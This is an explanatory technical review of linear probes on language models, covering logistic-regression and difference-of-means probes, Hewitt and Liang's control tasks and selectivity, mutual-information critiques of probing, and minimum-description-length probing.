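# Linear probes on language models: the control-task critique and the return of probing for truth and deception

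## What a probe is and what its accuracy was taken to show

Probing is a way to study what a neural network computes between its input and its output. Researchers record the numbers inside the network while it processes a text, then train a small separate classifier, the probe, to predict some property of the text from those numbers alone. The property might be whether a word is a noun, whether a sentence is true, or whether a chatbot's answer is a lie. If the probe predicts well on examples it wasn't trained on, researchers have usually concluded that the network represents the property.

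Many papers relied on that conclusion between about 2015 and 2019, mostly in studies of grammar. Critics undermined it between 2019 and 2021. In late 2022, AI safety researchers began to revive probing, hoping to detect falsehood and deception from a model's internals when its output shows no sign of them. The basic tool had hardly changed, so the old objections are also relevant to the new work.

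### Activations, layers and the linear probe

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a list of numbers. Each layer of the model then computes a new list for every token from the previous layer's lists, and can mix in information from other tokens. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. Layer 0 is the starting list, before any mixing, so it contains no information about neighbouring words. BERT, a 2018 Google model used in much of the early probing work, has 12 layers and 768 numbers per activation in its base version, and 24 layers and 1,024 numbers per activation in its large version.

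An activation with 768 numbers is a point in a space with 768 axes. A direction is an arrow in that space, and much of the later literature is about whether moving along one arrow corresponds to a property such as truth.

To train a linear probe, a researcher picks a layer and a property, runs a few thousand labelled texts through the model, and saves the activation h of the relevant token for each. Texts with the property get the label 1 and the rest get 0. The model's own weights stay frozen. The researcher then fits

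p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here w holds one weight per coordinate, w·h multiplies each coordinate by its weight and adds the results, and b is a constant. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z), maps any score z to a number between 0 and 1, so p is the probability that the probe assigns to the property. Fitting the probe means finding the w and b that give the correct labels the highest probability overall, which is ordinary logistic regression. For a property with many values, such as part of speech, the probe has one set of weights per value.

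The last step is to test the probe on held-out examples. With 768 coordinates, a linear probe can fit any labelling of 769 activations, barring coincidences in how they are arranged, so perfect accuracy on a small training set is not evidence that the probe will work on new examples. Researchers also usually add a penalty on large weights (an L2 penalty) to discourage this kind of fit. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) still uses this recipe. It rescales each coordinate to mean zero and unit variance, fits logistic regression with an L2 penalty, and scores new text by projecting its activations onto w.

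A multilayer probe, or MLP probe (for "multilayer perceptron"), puts a layer of nonlinear units between the activation and the output, so it can detect patterns that no weighted sum can. Suppose a property holds when two coordinates have the same sign, so that (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are positive examples and (1, −1) and (−1, 1) are negative ones. A linear probe would need w·h + b to be above zero at both positive points. The w·h terms cancel when the two scores are added, leaving 2b, so b must be positive. By the same argument, the negative points require b to be negative, so no linear probe works. An MLP probe can compute |h₁ + h₂| − |h₁ − h₂|, which is 2 for the positive points and −2 for the negative ones. The nonlinear layer makes this possible, but it also lets the probe do more of the computing itself.

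### Difference of means, worked by hand

An even simpler method than logistic regression gives a direction without any fitting. It subtracts the mean activation of the negative examples from the mean activation of the positive examples: θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻. Marks and Tegmark's *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) calls the result a mass-mean probe. Its direction can differ sharply from the logistic-regression direction, as a toy model with two-dimensional activations shows.

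In this toy model, the property is past tense, which adds (1, 0) to the activation, while present tense adds (−1, 0). Formal sentences also add (2, 2) and informal ones add (−2, −2), whatever the tense. One sentence for each combination of tense and formality gives four activations.

| Sentence | Activation | Score along (2, 0) | Score along (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past, formal | (3, 2) | 6 | 1 |
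| Past, informal | (−1, −2) | −2 | 1 |
| Present, formal | (1, 2) | 2 | −1 |
| Present, informal | (−3, −2) | −6 | −1 |

The past-tense mean is (1, 0) and the present-tense mean is (−1, 0), so the difference of means is (2, 0). This is the change that tense makes in the toy model. It works badly as a classifier because formality pushes two of the four sentences to the wrong side of zero.

Logistic regression starts out the same way. From w = (0, 0) every prediction is 0.5, and the first step of the fit goes along (2, 0). The two misclassified sentences then dominate the error and pull the second weight below zero. With a light penalty on large weights, the fit settles along (1, −1), where the formality contributions cancel and all four sentences are classified correctly. Without a penalty the weights would grow forever, since doubling them always makes correct predictions more confident.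 *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains that, in general, the difference of means depends only on the two class averages, while logistic regression optimises classification over all the training activations.

The direction (1, −1) tells the tenses apart, but the direction that changes the tense is (2, 0). Adding (2, 0) to the present formal activation (1, 2) gives the past formal activation (3, 2), which no multiple of (1, −1) can do. Marks and Tegmark found a similar difference in real models. Their mass-mean probes classified about as accurately as logistic regression, but the mass-mean directions had more causal influence on the models' outputs than the logistic regression directions. So a probe can classify every test example correctly without revealing the direction along which the model itself varies the property.

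### Scoring a probe

Accuracy is the share of test examples that the probe labels correctly. With a cut-off at zero, the difference-of-means probe in the table gets two of four right, or 50%. The false-positive rate is the share of negative examples that the probe wrongly flags. Here the negatives are the two present-tense sentences, and the probe flags one of them, so the rate is also 50%.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) does not depend on a cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one. The table has four such pairs, and the difference-of-means probe orders three of them correctly (6 is above both 2 and −6, and −2 is above −6 but below 2). Its AUROC is therefore 0.75, where guessing would give 0.5. Despite this AUROC, the probe's accuracy is no better than guessing because zero is a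 poor cut-off for it. At a cut-off of 4, its accuracy would be 75%.

The choice of measure matters even more for rare properties. If 10 of 1,000 answers are lies, a detector that never flags anything is 99% accurate. A detector that catches 9 of the lies with a false-positive rate of 1% also flags about 10 honest answers, so more than half of its flags are wrong.

### From word vectors to BERT

The first probing studies looked at static word vectors, which give each word the same list of numbers in every context. Köhn (2015), in *What's in an Embedding?*, trained linear classifiers on such vectors in seven languages to predict part of speech, case, gender, number and tense. For one common type of vector, accuracy on part of speech was about 94%. Köhn compared the results with a floor, set by always guessing the most common class, and an approximate ceiling, set by giving each word its most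 frequent label. If a linear classifier scores "noun" highest at two points, it also does so at every point between them, so Köhn concluded that high accuracy means the nouns lie together in a single convex region. He called this "a fairly strong statement about the structure of the vector space", but made no claim about what any system does with the vectors.

Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, tested whether classifiers could recover a sentence's length, words and word order from a vector representing the whole sentence. Some of these vectors were plain averages of the sentence's word vectors, which are the same whatever order the words come in. Yet a classifier given such an average and two words from the sentence could tell which word came first 70% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Part of the explanation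 is probably that some English words tend to come before others, so the classifier could beat guessing without the average preserving any word order.

The word "probe" comes from work on image recognition. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, attached a linear classifier to each layer of a trained network and kept the probes from affecting the network. They compared the probes to thermometers measuring temperature at many places at once. In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, probe error fell almost steadily with depth, from 0.99 on the raw pixels to 0.31 near the output.

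The error falls because deeper layers put information about the photograph into a more convenient format, not because they hold more of it. Each layer computes its output from what lies below it, and this processing can lose information about the input but never add any. Alain and Bengio illustrated the difference with a picture of a lion beside a dump of the image file as raw code. The code contains more information, but only the picture would make someone run away. A linear probe's accuracy therefore measures how conveniently the information is laid out. Yet Alain and Bengio also describe probes as a way to ask whether there is "any information" about some factor in a part of the model. That is a different question, and later work often treated the two as the same.

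Probes can also score well on untrained networks. On images of handwritten digits, passing the pixels through layers with random weights cut probe error from 8% to 2%. In *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) found the same effect in language when they tested sentence encoders on ten tasks with an MLP probe. On the tense of the main verb, two versions of an untrained recurrent network scored 84.9% and 89.2%. After they were trained to translate English into French, they scored 88.1% and 89.5%. The input word vectors already carried tense, and in 95% of the test sentences the main verb's tense was also the most common tense in the sentence, so the probe could easily find the answer even after random weights had mixed the vectors. Training made more difference on the depth of the sentence's parse tree, where the first version's score rose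 from 28.5% to 42.4%.

Probing grew quickly after the arrival of models whose word vectors depend on context, first ELMo and then BERT. Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*, ran linear probes on seventeen tasks. On a standard part-of-speech test, the best ELMo layer reached 97.3% and the best BERT-base layer 97.0%, close to the 98.0% of the best specialised system without such pretraining. These scores should be compared with the 90.5% that static vectors reached, because it shows that most of the score was available without any context.

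In the same study, the score could depend heavily on the choice of probe. For detecting grammatical errors, a linear probe on ELMo scored 29.4 and an MLP probe on the same model scored 47.5. These scores alone don't show whether ELMo held the information in a form that a weighted sum cannot extract, or whether the larger probe learned to do more of the task itself.

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tried to recover whole parse trees, which link each word to the word it depends on. Their probe learns one linear transformation of the activations so that the squared distance between two transformed words matches the number of links between them in the tree. Connecting the closest words then gives a predicted tree. The probe recovered 82.5% of the links from BERT-large and 59.8% from a baseline that ran ELMo's context-free word vectors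 through a random, untrained layer. Linking each word to the next, with no probe, recovered 48.9%. The random baseline is best compared with ELMo's own first layer, which has the same capacity but is trained, and scored 77.0%. That gap of about 17 points, measured with the same probe, is better evidence than a high score alone.

Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) drew the boldest conclusion from probe accuracy in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*. They gave probes access to successively more of BERT's layers and measured how much each added layer improved the score. Scores improved earliest for part of speech, then for sentence structure, then for who did what to whom, and last for which expressions refer to the same thing. Engineers used to arrange hand-built language systems in roughly this order, and Tenney, Das and Pavlick concluded that BERT "represents the steps of the traditional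 NLP pipeline". They also reported that 89% of the part-of-speech labels were already correct at layer 0.

### From "the probe predicts it" to "the model represents it"

All of this work rests on the inference that if a probe can predict a property from a model's activations, the model represents that property. Some papers stated it explicitly. Conneau and colleagues took a successful tense classifier to mean that the encoder was "storing readable tense information". Liu and colleagues wrote that if a simple model can predict a property from the vectors alone, "we can reasonably conclude" that the vectors encode it. Adi and colleagues used the negative form, that if no classifier can predict a property, it is not encoded, or at least not in a useful way.

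Whether high probe accuracy shows that a model represents a property depends on what "represents" means. It may mean only that the activations correlate with the property, which a good held-out score does establish for data like the test set. It may also mean that training led the model to work the property out and keep it in an accessible form, or that the model relies on the property in producing its output. Belinkov's (2021) review of the field, *Probing Classifiers*, found that papers switched between words such as "quality", "readability" and "usability" without defining them. Tenney and colleagues themselves warned that observing a pattern does not show how the model uses it. The first meaning is now standard, at least nominally. A survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding AI from the Inside*, takes high accuracy to mean that a property is decodable, and lists "the model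 uses it" among the claims that probing alone cannot support.

Critics found three gaps in the inference.

- The probe may do the work: Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) replaced the thermometer with the image of a craftsperson, whose results depend on skill as well as materials, and used random labels to measure the skill.
- The information may be trivially present, because the input words already give the property away and almost any processing, even by an untrained network, would leave it there to find.
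- The model may not use the information, in which case removing it from the activations would leave the model's behaviour much as it was.

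## Control tasks and selectivity

A probe trains on labelled examples, so it can learn distinctions from the labels that the model never learned. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, a blog post about his paper with Percy Liang, John Hewitt compares the model to a camera. A neural network can learn to name the objects in a camera's pictures, but that doesn't mean the camera has learned to recognise objects.

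The post also gives a toy example in which a language has three parts of speech, Q, R and S, and a model's activations separate Q from the other two but don't separate R from S. A probe should fail to tell R from S. But activations usually reveal which word the model is processing, so the probe can memorise from its training labels which words are R and which are S, and score well on a distinction that the model doesn't represent.

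### How a control task works

To measure this kind of memorising, Hewitt and Liang trained probes on a control task that can be learned in no other way. Their main experiment used part-of-speech tagging on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text labelled with 45 tags. To make the control task, they drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary and gave that tag to every occurrence of the word. For example, "run" is a noun in "a long run" and a verb in "they run", but in the control task it might be tagged as an adverb in both. They drew the tags in proportion to their real frequencies, so common tags stayed about as common as before.

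Because the tags are random, no rule connects them, so learning that "cat" is tagged as an adverb doesn't help a probe predict the tag for "dog". ELMo, the model being probed, finished training before the tags were assigned, so its activations can't contain them. A probe can therefore do well only by recognising each word from its activation and memorising the word's tag.

Each word also needs to keep the same tag throughout. If every occurrence had its own random tag, a probe could memorise its training examples but would do no better than guessing on new sentences, so test scores would not distinguish probes that memorise well from those that memorise poorly. With one tag per word, a probe can use the tags it memorised in training to label the same words in held-out text. The highest score it can expect is therefore the share of test tokens whose words also occur in the training set, plus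 a few correct guesses on the rest.

To compute selectivity, a researcher trains two probes of the same design on the same activations, one for each task, and subtracts:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

If two probes of the same type score 95%, one on the real task and the other on the control task, selectivity is zero, and the first probe could have reached its score largely by memorising words. If the control-task score is 40% instead, memorising can explain much less of the real-task score.

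### Linear and MLP probes on ELMo

Hewitt and Liang trained probes on ELMo's first contextual layer, using 39,832 sentences. They compared a linear probe with MLP probes with 1,000-unit hidden layers. The table gives their results for the linear probe and the MLP with one hidden layer, first with default settings and then with two ways of restraining the probe.

| Probe | Setting | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
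|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Default | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP | Default | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear | 40% dropout | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 |
| MLP | 40% dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| Linear | Rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP | 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

With default settings, the MLP beat the linear probe by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 21.6 points on the random ones. Its advantage on the real tags could easily come from its much greater ability to memorise. A second hidden layer made little difference. MLP probes were at least as popular as linear ones at the time, so the result cast doubt on much published work.

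The linear probe did far better, but it still got 71.2% of the random tags right. A score this high is possible because ELMo's activations have 1,024 coordinates, enough for a linear probe to fit arbitrary labels on about a thousand points. If the activations for each word stay fairly close together, the probe can memorise the tags of roughly the thousand most common words, which make up most of a typical English text.

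Hewitt and Liang also looked at the mistakes each kind of probe made. The MLP was better at telling nouns from adjectives, as in "rental equipment", but it often mistook singular proper nouns ending in "s" for plurals, as with "Systems" in the company name "Environmental Systems Co." They guessed, but did not test, that the activation carries one signal for looking plural and another for being a proper noun, and that the MLP combined the two into its own category.

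The linear approach was less accurate than the MLP on a harder task, which was to find, for each word, the word it depends on in the sentence's parse tree. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang randomly gave each word in the vocabulary one of three rules: point to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. The counterpart of a linear probe for this task is a bilinear one, which scores a pair of words by multiplying their two activations through a single weight matrix. It scored 89.0 on the real task and 82.4 on the control, for a selectivity of 6.6. (The paper's text gives 16.7 as the default result, but its table lists that figure under 40% dropout.) The MLP with one hidden layer scored 92.3 and 93.0, so it did slightly better on the random rules than on real syntax.

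These selectivities are not comparable with the part-of-speech ones, because three rules are easier to memorise than 45 tags. After Hewitt and Liang tuned every probe for selectivity, the MLPs were still more accurate, with the best scoring 92.8 against 91.0 for the bilinear probe. They concluded that ELMo holds some information about parse trees in a form that a bilinear probe cannot extract. They may be right, but the MLP's selectivity was only 3.0, so it may also have learned some of the syntax from its own training.

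### Limiting what a probe can memorise

Dropout, which sets a random share of the numbers to zero at each training step, was the most popular way of restraining probes. It helped the linear and bilinear probes but made the part-of-speech MLPs slightly less selective. This is probably because researchers use dropout to stop a network from fitting quirks of the training data that won't recur in new data. A word's random tag does recur, so dropout has no particular tendency to stop a probe from memorising it.

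Forcing the activation through a bottleneck worked much better. A linear probe for 45 tags has a weight matrix with 45 rows and 1,024 columns. Limiting the matrix to rank 10 makes the probe first reduce the activation to ten weighted sums, then score all the tags from those ten numbers. For an MLP, the equivalent limit is a hidden layer of 10 units instead of 1,000, which cuts the number of weights from about 1.07 million to about 11,000. The smaller MLP lost 0.1 points on the real tags and 12.2 points on the random ones. Ten numbers are apparently enough to tell parts of speech apart if words with the same tag already lie near one another, but they limit how well the probe can sort thousands of words into arbitrary groups.

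Training on fewer sentences also raised selectivity for part of speech. A probe can learn what nouns have in common from a few hundred sentences, but it can learn a word's random tag only by seeing that word. On the parse-tree task, however, training on fewer sentences greatly reduced accuracy on the real labels. A penalty on large weights worked better there, raising the selectivity of the MLP with one hidden layer from −0.7 to 6.2 while lowering its accuracy from 92.3 to 90.5.

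None of these methods worked across a broad range of settings, so a researcher who wants a selective MLP has to search for one. The search may not be worthwhile when a linear probe is good enough. On part-of-speech tagging, the tuned MLP had a selectivity of 16.6, well below the 26.0 of an untuned linear probe.

### Which ELMo layer represents part of speech better?

Earlier studies had found that probes read part of speech more accurately from ELMo's first contextual layer than from its second, and had attributed the difference to the layers themselves. Hewitt and Liang repeated the comparison using selectivity. They also included the untrained baseline that Hewitt and Manning had built on ELMo's context-free word vectors for their parse-tree study.

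| Activations | Linear: accuracy | Linear: selectivity | MLP: accuracy | MLP: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

With a linear probe, the first layer's accuracy is 0.6 points higher than the second's, but its selectivity is 5.4 points lower. Subtracting selectivity from accuracy gives the probe's accuracy on random tags, which falls from 75.7 on the untrained network to 71.2 on the first layer and 65.2 on the second, so words become harder to recognise further from the input. Knowing the word helps greatly in guessing its part of speech, so the first layer's higher accuracy may reflect easier access to the word rather than a better representation of part of speech.

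An MLP probe scored 97.1 on the untrained network and 97.0 on ELMo's second layer. Despite the nearly equal scores, probes on the second layer must have got more of their score from something ELMo learned, because they had less access to word identity.

Hewitt was careful about the first of these arguments, writing in the blog post that the result does not confirm the word-identity explanation and "merely reopens the question". Two years later, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) tested that explanation more directly in *Conditional probing*. They gave one linear probe both a word's context-free vector and its activation at a later layer, and gave another probe only the context-free vector. They scored each probe by how much uncertainty about the tag it removed, in bits. The difference between the two scores is what the later layer adds to the word itself.

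In an ordinary comparison on a set of 17 tags, the first layer scored 0.20 bits and the second 0.16. In the new test, the first scored 0.22 and the second 0.20. With a finer set of tags, the first layer's lead shrank from 0.04 bits to 0.01. Much of its advantage came from information already in the word vectors, as Hewitt and Liang had suspected, but it still led. Ranking the layers by selectivity would have put them in the wrong order, because selectivity penalises a layer for making words easy to recognise, whether or not the probe on the real task relied on them.

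### Is memorising random tags a fair test?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, agreed that probing needs controls but objected to control tasks because they remove all ambiguity. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but a control task always gives it the same tag, so the task doesn't much resemble language.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) applies the same control task to ELMo's context-free layer. An MLP probe scored 96.3 on the random tags and 93.7 on the real ones, a selectivity of −2.6. The random tags are easier here because the word alone determines them, while the real tag sometimes depends on context that this layer doesn't contain. The negative selectivity therefore reflects the ambiguity of English more than any fault in the probe. With other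 probe sizes, accuracy was higher on the real tags, so even the sign of selectivity can depend on the size of the probe. Voita and Titov proposed measuring description length instead, which accounts for the probe's complexity as well as its errors.

Pimentel and colleagues' next point was that the best solution to a control task has no learned weights at all. It is a lookup table that returns a word's training tag if the word appeared in training, and otherwise guesses the most common tag. Its accuracy is

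1 − (share of test tokens with unseen words) × (error rate of always guessing the most common tag)

If 3% of test tokens are new words and the most common tag covers 15% of tokens, the table scores 1 − 0.03 × 0.85, or about 97.5%. This is a weak objection, since Hewitt and Liang designed the task so that memorising would be the only way to solve it. But it does show that the test is narrow, because a probe can do more than look up words. It can also combine separate clues in an activation into a category that the model doesn't use, as the MLP may have done with "Systems", and a control task doesn't measure that ability directly. High selectivity makes memorisation a less likely explanation of a good score but doesn't rule out others, so Barez and colleagues go too far when they write that it shows that a representation "genuinely encodes" a property.

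Pimentel and colleagues also asked why memorisation should be penalised, given that learning words is a large part of learning a language. Memorisation does help a great deal on the real task. In *Pareto Probing* (2020), Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues found that a dictionary giving each English word a tag from the training data gets 86% of part-of-speech labels right. But the objection overlooks whether the model or the probe did the memorising. ELMo may have learned in training to group determiners together, or the probe may have learned from thousands of labelled examples that "the" is a determiner, and only the first is a fact about ELMo. Pimentel and colleagues reject this distinction on the basis of mutual information, an argument that deserves separate treatment. *Pareto Probing* nevertheless uses a probe's ability to memorise shuffled labels as a measure of its complexity, which is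 close to Hewitt and Liang's original idea.

Pimentel and colleagues proposed keeping the real labels and degrading the activations instead, for instance by replacing each one with a context-free vector for the same word. The gain from using the full activation then takes the place of selectivity. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (Zhu and Rudzicz, 2020) showed that the two methods have almost the same error in theory, if the randomisation is perfect and both methods score probes by log loss (a penalty based on the probability given to the right label) rather than accuracy.

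The practical evidence is less convincing. Across more than 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlation between the two measures was only 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Zhu and Rudzicz described this as high agreement because switching between accuracy and log loss within a single method gave equally low correlations. These results more naturally suggest that the choice of measure greatly affects which probe looks best.

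### When the model helps with the memorising

Another challenge came from Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022). In *Probing via Prompting*, they removed the separate classifier and had GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, produce the label as its next token. To specify the task, they put 200 trainable vectors before the text and kept GPT-2's weights frozen. They compared this method with an MLP probe and a linear probe on both the pretrained GPT-2 and a copy with all its weights randomly reset.

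| Method | Pretrained: real tags | Pretrained: random tags | Reset: real tags | Reset: random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| MLP probe | 94.01 | 69.58 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Linear probe | 89.56 | 48.75 | 38.84 | 35.76 |

The two standard checks on a probe, selectivity and performance on a reset model, give conflicting results for prompting. On the pretrained model, prompting has the lowest selectivity of the three methods, at 19.80, compared with 24.43 for the MLP and 40.81 for the linear probe. But on the reset model, prompting barely beats always guessing the most common tag, which scores 12.58% on the real task. This suggests that prompting learns very little on its own.

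Li and colleagues concluded that accuracy on a control task depends on the activations as well as the probe. All three methods got far fewer random tags right on the reset model, although the tags were equally unpredictable on both models. Hewitt and Liang had written that only the probe itself can learn a control task. The activations cannot contain the random tags in advance, but control accuracy still does not measure the probe alone. Any probe can memorise the tags more easily when the model keeps its words easy to tell apart.

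Hewitt and Liang's comparison of layers already relied on this, since the same linear probe memorised more from one ELMo layer than from another. So the prompting result mainly undermines the use of selectivity to compare different models, or to compare methods that intervene in a model with methods that only read from it. The trainable vectors in front of the text affect GPT-2's computation, so part of the memorising may happen in GPT-2 itself. The prompting result doesn't undermine the comparison between linear and MLP probes on ELMo's first layer. Both probes read exactly the same activations, so the gap between 71.2 and 92.8 can only come from the probes and how they were trained.

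Control tasks are also harder to apply to whole sentences, as Belinkov noted. Sentences, unlike words, rarely recur in new text. If a researcher gives each sentence a random label, every probe scores at chance on new sentences, however much it can memorise, so selectivity adds nothing to ordinary accuracy. This is a serious limitation for probes meant to distinguish true statements from false ones. Researchers have to attach the random labels to something else that recurs, as *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does with positions in a model's written reasoning.

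## Information content and ease of extraction

Control tasks depend on a distinction between a probe learning a task by itself and finding the answer in the activations. Pimentel and colleagues argued that this distinction disappears under the standard mathematical definition of information, so researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train. The argument is sound under that definition, but it also implies that a model's activations contain everything the input text contains, whatever the model has learned. Most later work has therefore tried to measure how easily a probe can extract a property rather than how much information the activations contain about it.

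### Probing as an estimate of mutual information

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. The entropy of a property T is

H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. In the English text that Pimentel and colleagues used, with 16 part-of-speech tags, the entropy of a word's tag is 3.61 bits. The conditional entropy H(T | R) is the average uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the activation R. Mutual information is the difference:

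I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Nobody can compute H(T | R) directly, because nobody knows the true probability of each tag given each activation. A probe offers estimates of those probabilities, q(t | r). Its cross-entropy is the average of −log₂ q(t | r) over the correct tags, which is the usual log loss in bits. Wrong probabilities always add to the loss, by an amount known as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

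cross-entropy = H(T | R) + KL

Because the KL divergence is never negative, H(T) minus the cross-entropy is at most the true mutual information, apart from sampling error. The best probe on multilingual BERT had a cross-entropy of 0.23 bits in English, so the activations hold at least 3.61 − 0.23 = 3.38 bits of information about the tag.

Every probe gives a lower bound on the information that activations contain about a property, and the probe with the lowest held-out loss gives the tightest bound. Restricting the probe can only loosen the bound, so Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 multilayer probes for each estimate and kept the one that did best on validation data. They call Hewitt and Liang's choice between an informative activation and a probe that has learned the task a "false dichotomy".

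Zhu and Rudzicz defended the dichotomy by rearranging the same equation:

cross-entropy = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL

A low loss can come from informative activations (a high I) or from a probe that fits closely (a low KL). For a single set of activations, I is fixed, so a better probe gives a better estimate of it. But probing studies mostly compare layers or models, and a difference in loss between them could come from either term.

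### Why BERT's activations hold exactly what the sentence holds

By the data-processing inequality, I(T; f(X)) ≤ I(T; X) for any function f, so a layer can lose information about T but never add any. This holds because anyone who has X can compute f(X), which means f(X) contains no information about T that X lacks.

Pimentel and colleagues added one assumption, that no two inputs share an activation. The proof then takes four steps.

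1. BERT computes its activations from the sentence S alone, so I(T; BERT(S)) ≤ I(T; S).
2. No two sentences have the same activations, so some function maps the activations back to the sentence. An enormous lookup table would do.
3. Applying the inequality to that function gives I(T; S) ≤ I(T; BERT(S)).
4. Both inequalities hold, so I(T; BERT(S)) = I(T; S).

The proof relies on nothing else about BERT, and it works for every property. For example, a text determines whether it contains an odd number of e's, so BERT's activations determine this too, although there is no obvious reason for BERT to count them. Hewitt and colleagues gave a starker example, in which each sentence gets its own arbitrary integer. These integers preserve as much information about any property as BERT's activations do, but nobody would call them a good representation of grammar.

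Pimentel and colleagues pointed out that two different sentences are extremely unlikely to share exactly the same vector, because there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many possible vectors. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved this for decoder-only transformers, the design of GPT-2 and Llama, in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. If the weights start at random values, the probability that two different prompts produce the same activation at the last token is zero, both before training and after any finite number of training steps.

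The proof treats the distance between two prompts' activations as a very smooth function of the weights, which must be either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by showing how to construct weights that give the two prompts different activations. They also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found no pair with matching activations, and they reconstructed 100 prompts exactly from GPT-2's activations at a single layer.

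The theorem does not cover BERT, which is not a decoder-only model, though similar reasoning probably applies. It also assumes exact numbers, whereas computers round them. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reports no collisions in Llama-3 or Qwen models at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, but a modest number when activations are rounded to 4 bits.

Whether a property is encoded is therefore the wrong question to ask of a probe, because trained and random models both encode anything that the input text determines. A failed probe does not show that the information is missing, contrary to what Adi and colleagues inferred. The result also changes the meaning of Zhu and Rudzicz's equation. If every layer holds the same information, the term I is the same for all of them, and every difference in loss between layers comes from how well the probe fits.

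### Gains over the word alone

The baseline that Pimentel and colleagues preferred to control tasks, a context-free vector for the same word, is an example of what they call a control function, c(R). The gain is the information lost by using it instead of the activation:

gain = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)) = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R)

They estimated both conditional entropies with the best probes they could train, using fastText, a set of static word vectors, as the main baseline. The table lists the results for English and Turkish in bits and also expresses the gain as a share of the total uncertainty.

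| Task | Language | Total uncertainty | Left with fastText | Left with BERT | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | English | 3.61 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.16 (4.4%) |
| Part of speech | Turkish | 3.03 | 0.23 | 0.36 | −0.13 (−4.2%) |
| Dependency label | English | 4.48 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.55 (12.2%) |
| Dependency label | Turkish | 3.95 | 1.17 | 1.12 | 0.05 (1.2%) |

A dependency label names the grammatical relation between two linked words, such as subject or object. BERT beat fastText on these labels in all eleven languages, with the largest gain in English. It beat fastText on part-of-speech labels in only five. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that BERT encodes little more about syntax than a simple baseline does.

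The percentages understate BERT's contribution because the word alone removes most of the uncertainty. In English, BERT removed about 40% of the uncertainty that fastText left about parts of speech, and 55% of what it left about dependency labels.

A true gain cannot be negative, since the control function only removes information, and Pimentel and colleagues attributed their negative estimates to the difficulty of fitting the probes on limited data. They also compared two baselines, one using fastText vectors and one that gives each word an arbitrary vector and improves it during probe training. Both identify the word, so in theory they hold the same information about its tag. In English, however, the learned vectors left 0.64 bits of uncertainty about the tag and fastText left 0.39. Even with large probes chosen to estimate mutual information, the experiments were largely measuring how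 easy the tags were to learn.

Zhu and Rudzicz used the same algebra to compare control functions with control tasks. In both methods, a researcher subtracts the loss on the real task from the loss on the control:

control task: difference = I(T; R) + KL(control) − KL(real) + constant

control function: difference = gain + KL(control) − KL(real)

The error has the same form in both lines and is small if the probe fits the control about as closely as the real task. With perfect randomisation, the two errors differ only by terms that don't depend on the activations.

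However, neither method randomises perfectly. Perfectly random labels would be independent of the activations, but in Hewitt and Liang's control task the word determines the tag, and the word can be recovered from the activation. FastText vectors still carry most of the information about part of speech. The equivalence therefore holds for idealised versions of the methods, which may help explain why they ranked actual probes so differently.

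### Counting the cost of the probe

Pimentel and colleagues accepted that BERT might make syntax easier to extract, but said they knew of no good way to measure ease. Voita and Titov proposed one. Suppose Alice and Bob both have a set of activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If both have a probe that gives the correct label probability p, an efficient code can send that label in about −log₂ p bits, which is few when the probe is confident and correct. But Bob doesn't start with a trained probe, so the total, called the description length, also includes the bits it takes for him to get one.

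One way to include that cost is the online code, in which Alice never sends the probe at all. She and Bob agree on its design, its random starting point and its training procedure. Alice sends the first t₁ labels with no model, at log₂ K bits each if there are K possible labels. Both then train identical probes on those labels, and Alice uses the probe's predictions to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels:

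L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(label | activation)

The sum runs over all the later labels, and each p comes from the probe trained on the earlier blocks. A probe that learns quickly reduces the number of bits needed to encode each later block.

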